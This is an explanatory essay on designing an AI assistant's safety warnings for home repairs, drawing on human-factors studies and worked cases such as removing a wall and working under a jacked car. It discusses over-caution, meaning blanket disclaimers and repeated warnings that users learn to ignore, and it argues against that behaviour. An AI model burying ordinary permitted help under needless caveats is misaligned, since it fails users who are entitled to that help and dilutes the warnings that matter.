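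Medical chatbots don't all err in the same direction. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool for doctors tended towards caution. But a model's stated confidence is little help in spotting its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that they understated. A developer should therefore estimate Hg by testing the assistant on each type of job rather than relying on its stated confidence.

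A conditional answer, such as "call an electrician if the panel feels warm", is reasonable if the user does the check and reports back. But the user may read it as permission to continue. The assistant should ask the user to stop work, do the check if it is safe, and reply before doing anything else. If the check isn't safe or the user can't do it, the assistant should assume the worse result.

### Removing an internal wall

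Suppose two homeowners in England want to join their kitchen and dining room. They write that a friend knocked on the wall between them and found it hollow, and that they have the weekend free to take it out. A hollow wall can still carry load from the floor above.

The assistant asks which way the floorboards run in the room above. They run parallel to the wall. Floorboards normally lie at right angles to the joists, so the joists probably cross the wall and may rest on it. The couple need a structural engineer whichever way the joists run, but seeing a reason for themselves may make them more likely to follow the referral.

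The assistant explains that the wall has to stay up until the engineer has visited. If it is load-bearing, the engineer will work out what size of beam must replace it and what the beam will rest on. The couple also need building control approval before the work begins. In the meantime, they can photograph both sides of the wall, note any sockets and pipes, and look for drawings of the house. They shouldn't open the plaster to look inside the wall, because the plaster may contain asbestos.

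The engineer confirms that the wall holds up the bedroom floor. The couple can save money by clearing the rooms and decorating afterwards themselves, but a builder should support the floor, remove the wall and install the beam. An electrician can move the sockets before the wall is removed. Building control needs to see the beam before anyone covers it with plasterboard.

Suppose instead that the couple ignores the referral. On Saturday afternoon they write that they have cut through two of the wall's upright timbers and a crack has appeared in the ceiling. They ask whether this is normal.

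The assistant should tell the user to leave their tools, get everyone out of both rooms and the bedroom above, and keep the doors shut. If the ceiling is sagging or they can hear creaking, they should get everyone out of the house and call 999. Otherwise, they should call the council's building control team, which deals with dangerous structures, and ask for an urgent visit. The assistant shouldn't ask for a photograph, because someone would have to stand under the ceiling to take it.

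The couple offer to go back in and wedge a post under the crack. The assistant tells them not to, because a post in the wrong place may not hold, and they would be under the crack while fitting it. The crack may be only in the plaster, but they should stay out until someone qualified has looked at it.

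## How should warnings be worded, timed and limited?

People can understand a true warning and still not act on it. The couple who cut into their wall, for example, had already received a clear warning.

### Where a warning can fail

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues describe the path from warning to action with the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. In its later form, which Mayhorn and Wogalter outline in *Preface to the Special Issue*, a source sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a voice. Before acting, the recipient must notice the warning, keep attending to it, understand and remember it, believe it, and feel motivated to act. A failure at one stage can block all the later ones.

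Suppose the user in the hall has just separated the old wires. The assistant warns them to test the loose ends again, because one may have become live.

| Stage | How the warning can fail |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The user's son is talking when the phone reads it out |
| Keeping attention | It is the fifth sentence of a long message, and the user stops at the third |
| Understanding | The user thinks "test" means trying the light switch |
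| Believing | The wires were dead ten minutes ago, so the user sees no reason for a change |
| Judging it worth the effort | The tester is downstairs |
| Acting | The user goes to fetch it, answers the door and forgets |

If 80% of users got past each of these six stages, only 26% would do the test (0.8⁶). Making the warning more noticeable would help at the first stage, but it wouldn't make the tester easier to get.

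The stages are less orderly in practice. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) suggests that a familiar warning can remind someone of a hazard even when they barely look at it. People also act safely for reasons unrelated to a warning, so counting everyone who complied overstates its effect.

### The price of obeying

The cost of compliance is the effort, time or money it takes to obey a warning. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) summarises several experiments that varied it. A sign on a broken door had almost no effect on which door people used unless there was another door a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball led more players to wear goggles, but only when goggles were available beside the courts. Warnings on bottles of spray cleaner increased the use of gloves only when gloves came with the bottle.

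*Warning compliance* (McKenna, 1988) describes an experiment in which students doing a chemistry task read a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer of them obeyed when obeying took more effort. Whatever the effort, they were more likely to obey if they saw one other person obey, and less likely if they saw that person ignore the warning. Someone repairing a car could therefore ignore a good warning to use stands after seeing a friend slide under the car without them.

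Most laboratory results probably overstate how many people would obey warnings at home. According to Visual Expert, a human factors consultant's website, research subjects don't face the usual drawbacks of complying. A householder who needs the car in an hour has a reason to hurry that a student taking part for course credit doesn't have.

An assistant can often make a warning easier to follow by preparing the user before giving it. If it asks the user to take the tester up the ladder at the start, the second test takes seconds. For a car repair, it can ask about axle stands before the user loosens a wheel nut, when borrowing a pair is still only a minor inconvenience.

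### Specific words beside the step

J. Paul Frantz, then an engineering doctoral student, told 80 undergraduates that he was studying background music and used a hidden camera to film them unclogging a sink and sealing a wooden plant stand. According to Pobojewski's *Product warning labels*, the students mostly scanned the labels for whatever would help them finish the job. When Frantz moved safety information from a separate warning section into the directions for use, the share who read it rose from 48% to 82%.

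More than twice as many students obeyed specific precautions, such as "open a window", as obeyed vaguer ones, such as "use in a well-ventilated area". Putting specific precautions in the directions produced six times the compliance of the original label. Pobojewski doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 5% to 30% or from 15% to 90%.

Wogalter and colleagues report that other experiments had mixed results on whether warnings work better before the instructions or within them. An assistant that gives one step per message mostly avoids this question, because the warning arrives with the step.

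In *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010), 187 students read a manual for installing memory in an old Apple computer, for either 15 seconds or five minutes. They then spent ten minutes choosing a laptop from advertisements before installing the memory without the manual. The computer had a specific label listing three precautions, a blurred copy of that label, a general label reading "Incorrect installation can damage your computer", or no label. The table averages the results for the two reading times.

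| Label on the machine | Unplugged it first | Wore the anti-static wrist strap |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 80% | 35% |
| Blurred | 48% | 17% |
| General | 29% | 9% |
| None | 43% | 18% |

The general label did no better than no label, and the apparent harm from it could be chance. The specific label repeated the steps after the manual was gone, and Smith's design can't separate the effect of that reminder from the effect of the wording. The reminder is still a good reason to put the required action in the warning. Even with the specific label, only about a third of participants wore the strap, perhaps because it was unfamiliar and took more effort than pulling out a plug.

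Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, what it can do to the person, and how to avoid it. The writer can leave out any part that the others make obvious. "Be careful" on its own lacks the last three.

### More striking warnings, much the same behaviour

In the United States, the voluntary standard ANSI Z535 sets a format for safety signs and labels, with a signal word, a coloured panel and often a symbol. *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002) reviewed studies comparing this format with plainer ones.

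| Situation | Plainer warning | Standard format |
|---|---|---|
| 420 racquetball players, sign about eye protection | 10% obeyed | 10% obeyed |
| 4,620 people approaching doors near a scaffold | More avoided the hazard than with no sign | About the same improvement |
| 37 people mixing what they thought were chemicals | Nobody looked at the sign first | Nobody looked at the sign first |
| Lap belts in Ford Escorts, labels of 1991 and 1994 | 58% wore them | 58% wore them |

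None of these studies was designed to test the standard, and in some the warnings differed in wording as well as format. Both scaffold signs worked, so the studies don't show that warnings are useless. But a safer door was close by, so obeying the signs took very little effort.

The people who mixed the chemicals also rated how likely they would be to wear gloves and goggles. Their ratings were 88 out of 100 for the standard sign and 69 for the plain one, although neither sign had affected what they did. A company that asks users which of two chatbot warnings seems more convincing could likewise choose one that doesn't change what users do.

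In another experiment, a warning label blocked the drawers of a filing cabinet until people removed it. Of 84 participants, 82 noticed the label, but only 14 followed its instruction to load the bottom drawer first, and 10 of those 14 hadn't read it. Capital letters and a warning triangle in a chat window may have a similarly small effect, especially if the user has already started the job.

### Why warning every time fails

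If a hazard is present in 1 job in 100 and an assistant gives the same warning in every job, 99 of the 100 warnings will be about a hazard that isn't there. People can stop paying attention to a warning they have seen many times without consequence, which is called habituation. Few householders will do 100 similar repairs, but they may see hundreds of cautions in chats about other things and learn to skip anything that looks like one.

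Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after a single repetition, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Similarly, Smith cites a study in which 35 people rated 12 products, and the more familiar a product was, the less likely they were to read its warning (a correlation of −0.66). Another study found a link for mildly hazardous products but not for dangerous ones such as pesticides.

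An assistant can ask a question first and warn only if the answer suggests danger. Suppose 1 job in 100 is hazardous, and the question detects 90% of the hazards but raises a false alarm in 5% of the safe jobs. In 100 jobs, the assistant would give about six warnings (0.9 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.85), and about 15% of them would be for real hazards, compared with 1% if it warned on every job.

The question misses one hazard in ten, so if users heed 70% of the selective assistant's warnings, it protects them from 63% of the hazards. An assistant that warns every time protects them from 30% if they heed 30% of its warnings, but it would be the safer of the two if they heeded more than 63%. The case for warning selectively therefore depends on how quickly people stop heeding constant warnings, and nobody has measured that for repair assistants.

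This argument doesn't apply to tests. Unlike rereading a warning, each test produces new evidence about the wires, so the user should prove a circuit dead every time, even if it nearly always is.

Changing the warning can slow habituation. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from rotating warnings on drinks than from a single label. An assistant can improve on rewording by mentioning a detail of the current job, such as the gravel under the jack.

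### When a warning earns its place

The assistant should give a warning when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its demand on the user's attention. This is the case when p × L × d > A, where p is the chance that the hazard is present, L is the harm if the user meets it, d is how much the warning raises the user's chance of avoiding it, and A is the demand on attention.

A includes more than reading time. Suppose the repair has one vital warning that prevents an expected loss of 15, and each extra warning reduces its effect by 4%. Each extra warning then adds 4% × 15 = 0.6 to the expected loss, even if it takes no time to read. The values in the table are invented and use the same scale as the earlier voltage test example.

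| Warning | p | L | d | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Electricity can kill", at every step | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| "A wire up there can stay live with the wall switch off", once, before the cover comes off | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 15 |
| "The cover may have a sharp edge" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The first two warnings concern the same hazard, but only the second includes information users may not know. Under this rule, a warning that changes nothing isn't justified, even if the hazard is severe.

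It is harder to decide how to handle dangers that users already know about. Visual Expert argues that people protect themselves from obvious hazards such as flames and sharp edges, so warnings about them may be unnecessary. But people also forget what they know while concentrating on something else, so Smith argues that experienced users need reminders. For someone like the Tasmanian man with the unchocked ladder, a short question at the right moment may work better than any statement of the danger.

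### "This is dangerous" and "I can't tell"

An assistant's warnings are calibrated if their strength matches the risk. A developer could check this by comparing jobs that got the strongest warnings with jobs that got mild ones, looking at how often the hazard was present and how severe it was. If the first group was no riskier than the second, the strength of a warning would not indicate the risk.

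Signal words are a poor way to convey how strong a warning is. The American standard ranks "danger" above "warning" and "warning" above "caution", but Young and colleagues found that people don't reliably perceive this order. The assistant can convey strength more clearly through its actions. It can mention a minor hazard in half a sentence, put a serious one beside the step, withhold the next step until the user has passed a check, or, as its strongest warning, refer the user to a professional.

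How bad a hazard is doesn't depend on how sure the assistant is that it exists. If a user sends a photograph of a jack standing on gravel, the assistant can reply, "Don't go under the car. The jack is on gravel and could tip." If the photograph cuts off the ground, the honest reply is, "I can't see what the jack is standing on. Stay out from under the car until you've told me."

Both replies keep the user out from under the car, but only the second asks for more information. If the assistant called the unseen ground dangerous and the user looked down at solid concrete, the user would have good reason to discount its next warning. The opposite mistake is to write "this may not be completely safe" about a jack that is visibly leaning, because the user may take that for a routine chatbot disclaimer.

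### Stronger and earlier alerts

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset assistant that overlays text and diagrams on what the wearer sees. A language model first maps which steps in the written instructions depend on others. Every five seconds, a second model checks recent camera frames for skipped steps and other mistakes. The system estimates how much each mistake matters and shows a fainter or bolder alert accordingly.

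For each action that a mistake affects, the system multiplies the action's importance by an estimate of risk to get a value r between 0 and 1. It combines these values into an impact, I = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, so two affected actions with values of 0.3 and 0.2 give an impact of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

Twelve people made scrambled eggs and a scented candle, using RegulAR for one task and a simpler assistant for the other. On a seven-point scale, they rated RegulAR's help in judging how urgent a mistake was at 5.8, against 4.2 for the simpler assistant. RegulAR raised five false alarms about skipped steps, compared with 45 for the simpler assistant, and detected slightly more of the steps that people really skipped. But people rated the two as almost equally disruptive, and six noticed that some of RegulAR's alerts came too late. The simpler assistant neither varied its alerts nor had a map,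 so the study can't separate the effects of these two features.

The formula would need a separate score for injury before it could be used for repairs. Half of an action's importance depends on how many later actions follow from it, and the other half on how far it is from the end of the job. In a job with ten steps in a row, a mistake in the last step scores no more than about 0.05, however risky it is. That is sensible for making a candle, where an early mistake spoils more of the work. But when someone replaces a light, the last step is turning the power back on, which could kill anyone still touching the wires.

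Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *TRAFA*, tested the timing of warnings. Twenty people saw a sequence of seven colours for one second, then tried to stack toy blocks in that order from memory. A camera tracked their hands, and the system predicted their movements about a second ahead. In some trials it gave an alert when someone was about to place the wrong block, and in others only after they had placed it.

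| Alert | Stacks with no mistake | Average errors per stack | Alerts per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 65% | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| After the mistake | 15% | 2.06 | 2.3 |
| None | 12.5% | 2.70 | – |

The first column overstates the benefit of early alerts. A stack counted as a failure after one wrong block, even if the person corrected it, so an alert that came after the mistake could not change the result. The alerts also gave the correct colour, so an early alert told the person the answer before they placed the block. Still, early alerts improved the results without being significantly more frequent, which fits the idea that the timing of alerts matters more than their number.

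People could safely pick up a wrong toy block and change their minds before stacking it, but touching a live wire is itself harmful, so a second's notice leaves little margin. In a planned repair, the assistant already knows which step comes next and doesn't have to predict the hand's movement, so it can give the warning while the user is still holding the phone.

### Disclaimers, guidelines and lawsuits

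General disclaimers have become much rarer in language models' medical answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave models from several years the same medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is no substitute for a doctor, fell from 26% for 2022 models to about 1% for 2025 models. There seems to be no similar count for repair advice, and current models may differ.

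Omitting a sentence such as "I am not a qualified electrician" does little harm, because users can't learn from it what the hazard is or what to do. But specific warnings, such as those about phone batteries, could disappear along with it, which would be dangerous.

AI developers' published guidelines now discourage needless caveats. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists them among the familiar failures of over-caution. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, advises them to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. This is close to the rule above, because a caveat that doesn't change what the user does has a d of zero.

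Fear of lawsuits pushes companies to add warnings. Under American product law, as Smith summarises it, a product that needs a warning is defective if the warning is missing or inadequate. Courts consider the strength of the warning's words and symbols, its size and its position. A manufacturer has no duty to warn about open and obvious dangers, such as a knife's sharpness, but adding a warning is cheaper than arguing later about what was obvious. Young and colleagues note that following the standard format may help a company defend itself, though they found no evidence that it makes people safer.

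How this law applies to a chatbot's answer is less clear, but companies have a similar incentive to add warnings. An injured user can point to a missing warning, but it is much harder to prove that someone overlooked the vital one because nine others surrounded it. A company can reduce the conflict by putting its general notice outside the conversation, as Bunnings did above its chat box, and keeping warnings within the conversation for hazards in the user's own job. The notice may help the company's lawyers, but the evidence from Smith's general label suggests it will do little for the user.

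### Rewriting a warning about a jacked car

Suppose a user has asked how to replace an exhaust bracket, and the assistant opens its answer with this warning, followed by nine steps:

> **WARNING:** Working on vehicles can cause serious injury or death. Anyone doing so should take safety precautions, wear suitable protective equipment and consult a qualified mechanic if unsure.

Every word is true, and the same text would fit an oil change or a flat battery. A better assistant would first have asked about stands, and made firm, level ground and chocked wheels part of the steps before lifting. Once the user writes that the car is up, it sends only this:

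> Stay out from under the car for now. Only the jack is holding it, and if the jack slips, the car can crush you. Reach in from the side to set two axle stands under the support points in your handbook, then lower the car onto them. Send me a photo showing the stands and the ground. If you don't have stands, lower the car to the ground and we'll stop there.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| It comes after lifting and before the user goes under | The hazard is now in front of the user, who can still avoid it |
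| It opens with the action | Someone who reads only one sentence stays out from under the car |
| "The car can crush you" replaces "serious injury or death" | The user can picture how the injury would happen |
| "Two axle stands" replaces "proper safety precautions" | The user doesn't have to know what the precautions are |
| Protective equipment has gone | Gloves and goggles don't help under a falling car, and can go beside the step that needs them |
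| It asks for a photograph | The assistant can check the result, and can tell from silence that it hasn't |
| It gives a way out for someone without stands | Obeying is possible even without the right equipment |
| The next step is missing | The user can't skip ahead to the bracket |

The new warning is longer than the old one, but the user gets it only once and nearly all of it is about this car. Nobody has tested it on people doing the job. Users could still ignore it, most likely because fetching stands is a nuisance.

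If the user replies, "I'll only be under there two minutes," they have understood the warning, so repeating it in capitals would be pointless. They either don't think the jack stands are worth the trouble or don't believe a car can fall that quickly. If they doubt the speed, the assistant can explain in one sentence that a jack that slips gives no time to get out. If they think the stands are too much trouble, it can ask whether a neighbour has some to lend. It should withhold the instructions for the bracket until the photograph arrives.
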